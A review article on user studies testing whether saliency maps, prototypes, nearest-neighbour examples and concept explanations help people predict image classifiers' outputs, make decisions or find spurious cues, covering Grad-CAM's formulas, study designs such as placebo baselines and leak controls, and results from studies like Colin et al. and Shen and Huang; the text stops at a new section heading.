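# User studies of saliency maps, prototypes and concept explanations for image classifiers

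## What do these explanations show, and how is their help to people tested?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "song sparrow" or "fire engine". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks. A training procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until the network reproduces the labels that people have given to a large collection of images. For a new photograph, the network computes a score for every class and uses the highest-scoring class as the label. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The label's percentage is called the confidence score, and it can be high even when the label is wrong.

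Neither the label nor the percentage gives a reason, and the classifier has far too many internal numbers for a person to read. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have therefore devised many methods meant to show why a classifier chose a label. Whether the resulting pictures help people has to be tested, which is harder than it looks because a person can find an explanation clear and convincing and still be unable to predict what the classifier will do with the next photograph.

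### How a heatmap comes about

The most familiar kind of explanation is the saliency map, or heatmap, a coloured layer over the photograph that marks the regions said to have influenced the output. Algorithms called attribution methods compute these maps. Many such methods exist, but user studies use Grad-CAM most often. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, of which 57% used Grad-CAM and 21% used SmoothGrad, the second most common method.

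Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. These networks pass a photograph through a series of layers. Each layer holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, which have high values wherever a particular pattern occurs in the photograph. The patterns are edges and blotches of colour in early layers, and may be something like a beak or a wheel in late ones. After the last convolutional layer, many networks merge the grids into lists of numbers that no longer have a position, so that layer is the best place to find both what is in the photograph and where it is.

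The calculation begins with the choice of a class, normally the one the classifier chose, and its raw score y, before the softmax. For every cell (i, j) of every feature map Aₖ, the computer works out the gradient of y, which is how much the score would rise if the value in that cell rose a little. Averaging the gradients over all Z cells of a feature map gives that feature map a single weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

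The weight is positive if more of the pattern would push the score up and negative if it would push the score down. The computer then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds them all together cell by cell, and replaces every negative result with zero:

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j))

A toy network might have two feature maps, one for streaky plumage with a weight of 0.5 and one for reeds with a weight of −0.2. In a cell over the bird's breast, the maps have values of 4 and 1, so the weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and the heatmap shows a warm spot. In a cell over the background, the values are 0 and 5, so the sum is −1.0 and the heatmap stays blank. The arithmetic is the same in real layers, which have hundreds of feature maps.

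Dropping the negative values restricts the heatmap to evidence for the chosen class, since negative cells probably belong to something else in the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues also used their heatmaps to locate objects in ImageNet, a large public image collection, and keeping the negative values raised the error rate from about 60% to 75%.

A Grad-CAM heatmap is coarse. For VGG-16, a network that many studies use, it is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which interpolation stretches over the whole photograph. The soft edges of the red areas come from this stretching, not from details in the photograph such as feathers or fur. For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues created Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged heatmap by the output of an older pixel-level method, guided backpropagation. Both versions calculate a heatmap for a specified class, so a single photograph yields as many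 heatmaps as there are classes. A heatmap shows only which places raised the class's score, so red over a bird's breast could mean that the colour, the streaks or the outline raised it.

Perturbation methods cover or alter each part of the photograph in turn and record how the score changes. Prototype-based explanations match parts of the photograph to stored parts of training images, so the user can see which bird in the training images had a similar wing. Concept-based explanations show how much properties such as stripes each contributed to the output. People name these properties or an algorithm discovers them. Nearest-neighbour examples, the simplest of these explanations, are the training images closest to the photograph in the classifier's internal representation.

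### From chosen examples to tests on people

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) observe in *HIVE* that researchers who propose a new method often argue for it with a few example pictures. The standard criticism of this practice comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), who wrote in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that evaluation in the field rested on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. By that definition, a claim of interpretability is a claim about people, and only evidence from people can support it.

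They wanted explanations only for some systems. A machine that sorts mail by postal code needs none, because the problem is well understood and errors do little harm. Explanations are needed when nobody can fully specify what the system should do, for instance because nobody can list every situation in which it might fail. Someone then has to inspect the reasons behind its outputs, and the explanation has to be good enough to make that possible.

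Doshi-Velez and Kim classified tests by how close they are to real use. The most demanding tests give real users the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Less demanding ones give lay people a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one, and most research on image classifiers uses these. The least demanding tests involve no people and compute a formal score. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought these most appropriate when human experiments had already validated the type of model, but they also accepted them when a method was immature or human experiments would be unethical.

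A few tests with people already existed. Participants in the 2016 study that introduced LIME, a perturbation method, said whether they trusted a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one, they took photographs containing exactly two kinds of object, generated an explanation image for one of them, and asked 43 workers which of the two it depicted. Workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would get about 50%, so guided backpropagation conveyed essentially nothing about the class and Guided Grad-CAM conveyed a little.

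In the other experiment, 54 workers compared two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, on images that both had labelled correctly. They saw one explanation from each network and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2. The average rating favoured VGG-16 by 1.00 with guided backpropagation and by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. People could tell which network was better from Guided Grad-CAM, but they could do so nearly as well from the older method, guided backpropagation. Both experiments compared types of explanation, with no control group that saw none, and neither asked people to predict an output or make a decision about a new photograph.

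Researchers disagree about how far the field has since met the demand for human tests. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a database of scientific literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people.

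That percentage is almost certainly too low. The search could find only papers that mentioned their human test in the title or abstract, and Müller, looking for similar studies, noticed that abstracts often leave it out. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. But they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences that found one in five. A more recent literature survey in *Position* (2026), carried out with a language model, found 11%, though it left out venues for human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. For machine-learning papers, between a tenth and a fifth therefore seems a better estimate than "fewer than 1%". By comparison, 56% of papers in the 2026 survey claimed to have tested faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the classifier's output. The user studies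 also vary in quality. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable.

### One photograph, two kinds of question

Suppose a photograph shows a Lincoln's sparrow among reeds, and a classifier labels it "song sparrow" with 62% confidence. The two species look similar, and telling them apart is an example of fine-grained classification. A Grad-CAM heatmap for "song sparrow" has a red patch over the streaked breast and a fainter one over the reeds.

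An experimenter can show people this heatmap and ask them to predict which label the classifier will assign. The correct answer is "song sparrow", because that is the classifier's output, even though the label is wrong. This test is called forward simulation, and how well people can do it is the classifier's simulatability. In a variant called counterfactual simulation, people predict how the output would change if the input were different, for example if the reeds were cropped away. The experimenter can also ask people to judge whether the classifier is biased, meaning that it depends on a spurious cue. Reeds would be a spurious cue if they surrounded most of the song sparrows in the training images, because reeds do not make a bird a song sparrow.

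The same heatmap can serve as decision support. Participants see the photograph, the label "song sparrow", the heatmap and perhaps the 62%, and must name the bird themselves. In this task, the correct answer is "Lincoln's sparrow". The usual measure is human-AI team accuracy, the share of correct final decisions when a person decides with the classifier's help. A participant who accepts "song sparrow" because the red patch is in a plausible place, on the breast, shows overreliance, the acceptance of the classifier's output when it is wrong.

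So the answer "song sparrow" counts as a success in one test and a failure in the other. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of explanations for bird images, scores the two separately because a participant can identify the bird but fail to predict the classifier's error, or predict the error without knowing the bird. Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 54% asked participants about the classifier, 40% asked about the image, and the rest did both. The choice depends on the intended user. A developer or safety inspector wants to know what the classifier will do, while a birdwatcher or radiologist wants the right answer about the image. Some researchers call questions about the classifier "proxy tasks" and warn against treating success in them as evidence of better decisions, which is a fair warning except when the user's job is to check the classifier.

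Forward simulation also has a formal version. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, treat the participant as a predictor of the predictor. The participant first studies K images, each with the classifier's output and an explanation, and then predicts the outputs for new images. A second group studies the same images and outputs without explanations. The usefulness of the explanation is a ratio:

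Utility-K = P(prediction matches output, after training with explanations) / P(prediction matches output, after training without)

If people score 80% with heatmaps and 64% without, the ratio is 1.25. A ratio of 1 means the explanations did not improve people's scores, however much people liked them. The formula does not use the image's true label.

### What the comparison condition decides

The denominator strongly affects that ratio, as it does in any study of explanations. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) is an unusually clear example. The study asked 1,058 Mechanical Turk workers to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Its network outputs an age instead of a class, but the same design applies directly to classifiers. The workers were randomly assigned to groups that saw different things, and the study measured how many years each guess was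 off.

| What the workers saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Face only | 10.0 |
| Face and predicted age | 8.4 |
| The same, with a genuine heatmap | 8.0 |
| The same, with a heatmap from a network trained on a spurious cue | 8.5 |
| The same, with a random heatmap | 8.7 |
| (The network's own predictions, no person involved) | 8.5 |

People who saw the genuine heatmap had an error two years lower than people working alone, but only 0.4 years lower than people who saw the predicted age without a heatmap, a difference that is not statistically significant. Their error also did not differ significantly from that of people shown the random heatmap, which mostly highlighted the background. Almost all the help came from the predicted age. The groups were large enough to give a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference, so the study may have missed a smaller benefit from the heatmap.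 Reporting only the "face only" and "genuine heatmap" rows could have made visual explanation look clearly helpful.

To isolate an explanation's effect, studies compare people who see it with a no-explanation baseline, people who see only the same images and outputs. But an extra picture may make people pay more attention, or please them, whatever it contains. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, found with a chess-teaching assistant that most explanations raised users' satisfaction regardless of their quality. Some studies therefore use a placebo explanation, a map that looks like an explanation but does not depend on the classifier. Chu and colleagues' random heatmap is one. Colin and colleagues used a subtler one, a map of whatever stands out visually in the photograph. If a genuine heatmap helps people no more than a placebo does, its information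 about the classifier was not what helped. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied the heatmap's correctness by degree. Its participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify time-series plots, with heatmaps that overlapped the decisive stretch of the plot by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group.

Confidence scores are a stronger baseline than many studies account for. The classifier produces them anyway, and a person who sees "62%" already knows to be careful. A heatmap that only helps people spot doubtful cases may just duplicate the score. Müller found several studies that gave people the score and then added a heatmap. Some report an improvement, others report none, and in one the heatmap did harm.

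In forward simulation, people can learn a good deal from plain examples, meaning images shown with the classifier's outputs and no explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested explanations for text and for tables of data. With tables, their participants correctly predicted 71% of a two-way classifier's outputs before seeing any explanations. A study without that control would have credited the explanations with all of that accuracy.

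Chance is the weakest comparison. When people pick one of four options, guessing gets 25%. A higher score shows that the explanations contain some usable information, but it doesn't show whether they would help a user who already has the label and the confidence score. Kim and colleagues still had a good reason to measure against chance, related to how participants can get the right answer without understanding anything.

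### Leaks and prior knowledge

One such way is for the explanation itself to reveal the classifier's output. Colin and colleagues imagine an attribution method that only encodes this output. It might colour the left half of the picture for "song sparrow" and the right half for "Lincoln's sparrow". Participants who saw this map during a forward simulation test would soon predict every output correctly without learning anything about how the classifier works.

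Real methods also reveal the predicted class, though less obviously. LIME, in the form that Hase and Bansal describe, comes with a predicted probability that nearly gives away the answer. A Grad-CAM heatmap can reveal the prediction because it is computed for a chosen class, usually the one the classifier predicted. If the photograph contains a sparrow and a squirrel and the heatmap highlights the squirrel, the participant answers "squirrel". The heatmap reveals less when the choice is between two similar sparrow species, since a highlighted breast could fit either label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves mathematically that an explanation built around the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is, by leaving out features that count against it. In forward simulation this inflates the score. In decision support the participant sees the label anyway, but an explanation that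 omits the contrary evidence can encourage overreliance.

The usual remedy is to show explanations only while participants are learning and remove them for the test. Participants then have to apply a rule they have learned to new images, for instance that the classifier relies on a bird's breast and ignores its tail. This is demanding, perhaps more so than real use, where the heatmap would stay on the screen. Colin and colleagues made the test easier by letting participants look back at the training examples, so that poor memory would not be mistaken for poor understanding.

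People can also use prior knowledge to predict a classifier's output without using the explanation. If a classifier labels 90% of bird photographs correctly, a birdwatcher who ignores the heatmap and simply names each bird will match its output about 90% of the time. To prevent this, an experimenter can choose test images so that the classifier is right on half and wrong on half. With two classes, naming the bird then predicts the output no better than tossing a coin. However, this selection makes the classifier seem much worse than the one people would meet in practice. Using unfamiliar images also helps. In one experiment, Colin and colleagues used two plant families whose leaves lay people cannot tell apart by shape.

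Hase and Bansal combined several of these precautions. They kept the explained examples separate from the test items, compared their effect with that of unexplained examples, balanced the items by whether the model was right, and required participants to answer every item so they couldn't skip the hard ones. They tested five kinds of explanation with 32 trained undergraduates and found few clear benefits. LIME raised accuracy on tabular data by 11 percentage points, and a prototype method raised it by nearly 10 points in counterfactual simulation. Colin and colleagues object that the participants saw the same items first without explanations and then with them, so they might have improved through practice alone. In their own study, Colin and colleagues put different people in each group.

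Visible class names are the hardest part of the problem, because participants can draw on everything they already know about the named class. Language models seem to use the same shortcut. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines them as cheap substitutes for human participants in simulation tests, and reports that when class names were visible, concept explanations changed the models' answers only slightly compared with matched no-explanation baselines. Its proposed reason is that the models mostly solved the classification task from what they already knew.

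Kim and colleagues showed participants a photograph and four candidate predictions, each with an explanation but no class label, and asked them to pick the correct prediction from the explanations alone. Most of their studies used bird species, which few lay people know. This design is about as good as any at excluding prior knowledge. It also removes the usual baseline, because without labels, participants who saw no explanations would have no basis for choosing. Kim and colleagues therefore measured performance against the 25% expected from guessing. Their percentages cannot be compared directly with those from studies whose control group saw labels and confidence scores.

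## Do heatmaps help people predict what a classifier will do?

In user studies, the effect of heatmaps on people's accuracy in predicting a classifier's output has ranged from a gain of about 20 percentage points to a loss of about 10. Heatmaps should help in principle, because several of them together can show which features the classifier keeps relying on.

### A small gain with cats and horses

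For *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) recruited 64 people with a technical background. The team had retrained the classifier, VGG-16, to list which of 20 kinds of object it found in a photograph. Participants looked at 14 new photographs. For seven of them, they predicted whether the classifier would report a cat, and for the other seven, whether it would report a horse. They earned 50 pence for each correct prediction, on top of their fee.

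For each photograph, participants could consult twelve similar training images and the classifier's results on them. The classifier had found the animal in six of these images, missed it in three, and reported an animal that was not there in three. Half the participants also saw a heatmap beside each training image. Nobody saw a heatmap of the photograph itself, because it could have revealed the answer.

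The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes the score for a class back through the network one layer at a time. At each layer, LRP divides the score among the units that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share. Red pixels supported the class and blue ones counted against it. In one map for a correctly labelled train, the red pixels followed the lines beneath the train, which suggests that the network had learned to recognise trains by their rails.

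Participants who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.045), and both scores are low for a yes-or-no question. Always answering "yes, it will report the animal" would have been right for 10 of the 14 photographs (71%), because the set included no photographs in which the classifier correctly reported nothing. Some participants also saw a bar chart of the classifier's ten highest scores for each training image, but the chart made no significant difference.

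The scores were low because people often failed to predict the classifier's errors. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, but only 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses, both below chance. They expected the classifier to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only 42.9% of the photographs.

The paper's conclusion appears to give slightly better figures for participants with heatmaps, 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses. If so, participants without heatmaps must have scored about 45% and 30%, and the two groups did equally well on correct detections. Heatmaps would then have helped only on the classifier's errors, mostly on misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from this breakdown because they had not fully balanced the order of the photographs.

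The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what participants believed about the classifier. Before each prediction, participants listed features they thought the classifier was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 83.9% of the features they named were ones a map could highlight, such as legs, tail or outline. Without heatmaps, the share was 54.6%, and participants mentioned the background or colours more often.

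A heatmap can show that a horse's legs matter to the classifier, but people still can't tell how much they matter, or whether the classifier will find a horse whose legs are behind a fence. Properties of the whole picture, such as contrast, cannot appear as a highlighted region. When the classifier misses an object, the heatmap is nearly blank because the network found little evidence to highlight.

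### Guessing the wrong label

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, put heatmaps on the test photographs themselves and used only photographs that an ImageNet classifier had mislabelled. They told Mechanical Turk workers the correct label and asked which wrong label the classifier had given. Workers chose from five options, four of them picked at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

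Workers in the heatmap condition saw five maps at once. One came from Grad-CAM and one from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the photograph. The other three came from a perturbation method that keeps the most important 20%, 40% or 50% of the photograph and blacks out the rest.

Shen and Huang ran the experiment twice, with 150 workers in all. The first time, the two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. The second time, both conditions used the same 200 new photographs, and each worker could join only one. Heatmaps made people worse at the task in both experiments, and both differences were statistically significant. They also sorted the errors by likely cause.

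| Likely cause of the error | First experiment: without / with heatmaps | Second experiment: without / with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Network used only part of the object | 76% / 77% | 52% / 57% |
| Network labelled another object in the picture | 77% / 83% | 71% / 74% |
| Object looks like something else | 87% / 71% | 84% / 66% |
| Network relied on the background or setting | 75% / 54% | 59% / 41% |
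| ImageNet's own label is doubtful | 78% / 71% | 77% / 67% |
| All errors | 81% / 73% | 73% / 63% |

The harm is concentrated in two rows, look-alike objects and misleading settings. The small gains in the top two rows are not significant, but they make sense. If the network has labelled a different object in the picture, a heatmap can highlight that object.

The high scores without heatmaps probably explain much of the loss. With four random distractors, the classifier's wrong label was often the only option that resembled the photograph, so people could find it by asking what else the object looked like. Five maps, three of them mostly black, may have drawn their attention from the object's overall shape to fragments of it. Shen and Huang offer other possible reasons, including that attribution methods may work worst on images the classifier gets wrong. Because they showed all five maps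 together, we cannot tell from their results whether a single good map would have helped.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues suspected that whether heatmaps help depends on the task, so they ran the same experiment on three tasks. They gathered data from 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk, and 723 passed the screening for the main comparisons, about 30 in each condition of each task.

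In each of the experiment's three sessions, participants studied five training images with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its output for seven new images. Explanations appeared only beside the training images. One group saw no explanations, as a baseline, and another saw the placebo maps.

Six groups each saw genuine heatmaps from a different attribution method. The simplest, Saliency, colours each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would alter the class's score. SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients refine this idea. The other two methods were Occlusion, which is a perturbation method, and Grad-CAM.

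The first task used images of wolves and huskies, as the LIME study had, and a classifier that relied on whether the background was snow or grass. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explains that the classifier got half the images shown to participants wrong, to control for their prior knowledge.

Utility-K, the ratio of accuracy with explanations to accuracy without, gives one number per session. For Grad-CAM on wolves and huskies, the three are:

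- after 5 training images: 77.6 / 55.7 = 1.39
- after 10 training images: 85.7 / 66.2 = 1.29
- after 15 training images: 84.1 / 62.9 = 1.34

The overall Utility is the area under the curve through these points, which here equals their average, about 1.34. Grad-CAM raised accuracy from about 62% to about 82%. Most of the effect appeared in the first session. Five heatmaps were enough for many participants to notice the background, while people without heatmaps had to discover it from the pattern of labels, and most did not.

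| Explanation in training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

On images of wolves and huskies, people predicted the classifier's output significantly better with Grad-CAM, Occlusion or SmoothGrad maps than with no explanation. Placebo maps did not help, so the benefit came from what the real maps showed.

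The second task used the leaves of the two plant families, which differ in details such as the veins and the margin. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave significant gains on this task. People without explanations already predicted about 75% of the outputs, so the highest possible Utility was 1.33, slightly below the 1.34 that Grad-CAM reached on wolves and huskies. Saliency, at 1.13, closed about two-fifths of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, compared with a little over half for Grad-CAM in its task.

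Saliency, one of the weakest methods on wolf images, did surprisingly well on leaf images. A coarse Grad-CAM patch is enough to show that a classifier uses snow, while a pixel-level map may be better at picking out veins. This would explain the reversal, but Colin and colleagues did not test it directly. Faithfulness scores did not predict which methods would help.

For the third task, they used a standard network trained on ImageNet and two classes that it often confuses, the kit fox and the red fox. Again, the network had misclassified half the images. No method beat the baseline, and the groups did not differ significantly. Grad-CAM had the lowest Utility, 0.90, though it had been the best method on wolves. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it showed nothing like the 20-point gain from the first task. Colin and colleagues think the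 maps did not help because they highlighted similar regions in the two species, since a map shows which regions the network uses but not which features it detects there.

The wolf result is close to a best case. The classifier relied on one simple cue that anyone can describe and spot in a new photograph. Few classifiers in real use have a flaw this strong and this easy to describe.

### Foreseeing errors

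People's habit of expecting correct outputs kept scores low in the cat and horse study. Researchers at Rutgers University have studied this habit. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) describes it as a kind of projection, in which people assume that a classifier sees what they see. In its experiments, heatmaps made participants less likely to predict that the classifier would give the true label.

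Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, tested whether heatmaps could correct this assumption where it is most misleading. Natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs that people recognise easily but a network confidently mislabels. In one, the network labelled an accordion as a breastplate. They mixed such images with ordinary errors and correct classifications, 89 images in all, and asked 160 people to predict which of two labels the classifier had given each one. When the classifier was wrong, the two labels were its actual output and the correct label, so anyone who assumed it was right would predict wrongly.

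A quarter of the participants saw no explanation, a quarter saw heatmaps, and a quarter saw four example images, two from each class. The rest saw both. Folke and colleagues report their results as coefficients of a logistic regression, which adds up effects on a scale of log-odds. A total of x on this scale corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). For adversarial images without explanations, x is −1.06, or a 26% chance of a correct prediction. Heatmaps add 1.01, which gives −0.05, or 49%. The same conversion for the other cases gives these approximate figures for a typical participant:

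| | No explanation | Heatmaps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |
| Ordinary error | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Natural adversarial error | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |

Heatmaps nearly doubled people's success on adversarial images and helped more with these than with ordinary errors. Folke and colleagues suggest that this is because the network tends to attend to strange features in adversarial images, which the heatmap makes visible. Examples helped less than heatmaps, and people did slightly worse with both than with heatmaps alone.

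Even so, 49% is about what random guessing would achieve. The heatmaps made people less confident that the classifier was right, but did not enable most of them to foresee its errors. When the classifier was right, heatmaps also lowered the accuracy of people's predictions by about two or three percentage points. By the figures in the table, heatmaps would improve predictions overall only for a classifier that is wrong on more than about 14% of images. A more accurate classifier would make too few errors for the gains to make up for this loss. Heatmaps may still be worth showing in that case, because catching an error may matter more than avoiding a false suspicion.

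The heatmaps may also have revealed the classifier's output, since participants saw one for the image they had to judge. The examples were even less neutral, because the team had chosen them to lead a simulated learner to that output.

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) describes a similar two-choice experiment that used 89 images and showed participants heatmaps but no examples. According to Müller's summary, heatmaps again helped mainly when the classifier was wrong. Müller also reports that in the earlier belief-projection experiments, explanations made people worse at predicting correct outputs, so the trade-off that Folke and colleagues observed is probably real.

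Nearest-neighbour examples can also have both benefits and drawbacks. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label photographs as related to baseball. One group also saw the four nearest neighbours of each photograph. In the last of three blocks, this group predicted 14.3 of 20 outputs correctly, compared with 12.8 for people who saw only the photograph.

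The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 images. Someone who knew the true class and always predicted that the classifier would be right would have scored 14, well above the control group and almost level with the group that saw neighbours. Seeing neighbours also made participants worse at identifying the true class themselves. They were correct 92% to 93% of the time, down from 99% in the first block, which showed no neighbours.

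### How recent studies deal with leaks

Explanations that leak the classifier's prediction can badly distort results. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* uses language models in place of participants and includes a trivial "explanation" that only names the predicted class. When the real class names were hidden from the language models, this label outperformed every genuine method in the comparison.

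Studies from 2025 and 2026 guard against the problem to varying degrees. *VisionLogic* (2025), which proposes a concept-based method, has the strictest design of these. As in the study by Colin and colleagues, participants see explanations only in training, so they can use only what they have learned, and a control group sees no explanations.

*Keeping Parts Honest* instead adapts the design of Kim and colleagues. Its 33 participants saw four unlabelled explanations and picked the one they thought belonged to the bird's true species. With the best of four methods, a new part-based classifier, their choice matched the classifier's output 51.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

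This design can still reveal the classifier's prediction if the explanation for the predicted class looks stronger than the others. The pilot had no group without explanations, and its participants were trying to identify the bird rather than predict the classifier's output. Its simulatability score is therefore weak evidence that participants understood what the classifier would do.

In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026), participants' only task is to identify the class from the heatmap. The study covers models that connect images with text and can produce a heatmap for a word the user enters, such as "horse". These heatmaps often highlight a dog when the word is "cat", because the model represents related words in similar ways. Bilgiç and colleagues devised a correction that removes the shared part of the representation before computing the map.

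They then showed heatmaps to 200 people and asked which class the model was focusing on. Each photograph contained at least two objects, and participants chose one of two objects or "none of them" without seeing the name of the class the map was made for. The correction significantly improved their accuracy across five attribution methods. This is good evidence that the corrected maps are more specific to their class, similar to the evidence for Guided Grad-CAM from the two-object test by Selvaraju and colleagues. However, participants did not have to predict the model's output, so the study did not test forward simulation, and it compared maps only with other maps.

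*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports the largest recent forward simulation test, which used time-series plots instead of photographs so that its 200 participants could not rely on visual intuition. The heatmaps stayed on the screen while participants practised on 20 plots with feedback and then predicted the classifier's outputs for 20 more. Even when the heatmaps were fully correct, only some participants predicted the outputs well above chance.

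### When the classifier looks in an unexpected place

The clearest gains came with a classifier that identified wolves by snow and with natural adversarial images. In both cases, the classifier relied on something people would not have thought of. If heatmaps help because they reveal something surprising, they should add nothing when people already know which parts of an image the classifier uses.

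*Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) supports this with a study of driving scenes. Its 68 participants predicted which vehicles an object detector would find, which it would miss, and where it would report a vehicle by mistake. They also judged whether covering part of a vehicle with noise would change the detector's output. They did both tasks before and after a training phase in which everyone saw the detector's results and half also saw heatmaps. The tests themselves did not include heatmaps.

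Training made people better at predicting the detector's false alarms and the effects of covering something up, but not at predicting which vehicles it would miss. Heatmaps did not improve any of these predictions; people learned just as much from seeing the detector's outputs alone. Eye tracking suggested that this was because participants were already looking at the features that mattered to the detector.

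In Shen and Huang's study, heatmaps made people worse at guessing the classifier's label even when it relied on an unexpected cue, as when it labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" although there was no curtain in the picture. But their workers saw each error on its own, with an easy choice of options, so they couldn't learn a rule from a series of maps. Colin and colleagues' participants saw the same cue repeatedly. A heatmap seems most useful when the unexpected cue recurs across many images and people can recognise it in new ones.

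Look-alike classes offer no such cue. A participant who has learned that the network relies on a fox's ears can look at the next fox's ears and still not know whether the network will classify it as a kit fox or a red fox.

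## Do heatmaps help people find a classifier's hidden flaws?

Someone checking a classifier before its release may only need to notice that it relies on something it should not, such as snow, and does not have to predict every output. This reliance is hard to notice from the predicted labels alone, because a classifier that uses a spurious cue can still be right about nearly every image the checker sees.

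### Snow behind the wolves

The best-known evidence that heatmaps can expose a hidden flaw comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. Like other perturbation methods, LIME alters patches of a photograph and records the classifier's scores. It then fits a simple formula that gives each patch a weight, and displays the patches with the largest weights.

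For their test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels but no explanations. Eight labels were right, but a wolf without snow was labelled "husky" and a husky on snow was labelled "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions.

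Of the 27 participants, 10 trusted the classifier before the explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who named snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

The second change is large, but no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and being asked again may have prompted people to reconsider. The later wolf experiment by Colin and colleagues did have a control group, and given its result, most of the gain probably came from the explanations. The fall in trust is harder to interpret. Nobody in the LIME study judged a sound classifier, so the explanations may have made the students more suspicious in general. The test was also fairly easy, since both errors pointed to snow and nearly half the students had thought of snow before seeing the explanations.

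### Picture or caption

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) studied a less obvious case in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption written in the image. For one network the caption always matched the object, and for another it was always random. To find out what each network relied on, they tested it on photographs without captions, where a network that depended on them would lose accuracy. For cabs, all four networks relied mostly on the picture.

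Fifty Mechanical Turk workers then each judged either the network with matching captions or the one with random captions. They saw four photographs at a time with heatmaps from SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They also rated their confidence.

Workers identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The share of "very confident" ratings was similar for right and wrong answers. With the matching captions, workers wrongly thought the caption mattered more for cabs. Whenever the maps from one of the two attribution methods led workers to the right answer, the maps from the other did not.

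Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues were arguing for their own alternative to heatmaps, TCAV, which computes how sensitive a class's score is to a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example pictures. TCAV's scores matched the networks' behaviour well, but no workers judged the networks from those scores, so the experiment is evidence against the heatmaps but doesn't show that people do better with TCAV. It also had no group without heatmaps.

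The result is still surprising, because these workers already knew the two candidates and only had to compare them. The wolf classifier used the background and ignored the animal, so its map had one obvious interpretation. But when a map highlights both the cab and the word "cab", the viewer has to judge which influenced the classifier more.

### Would you sell this classifier?

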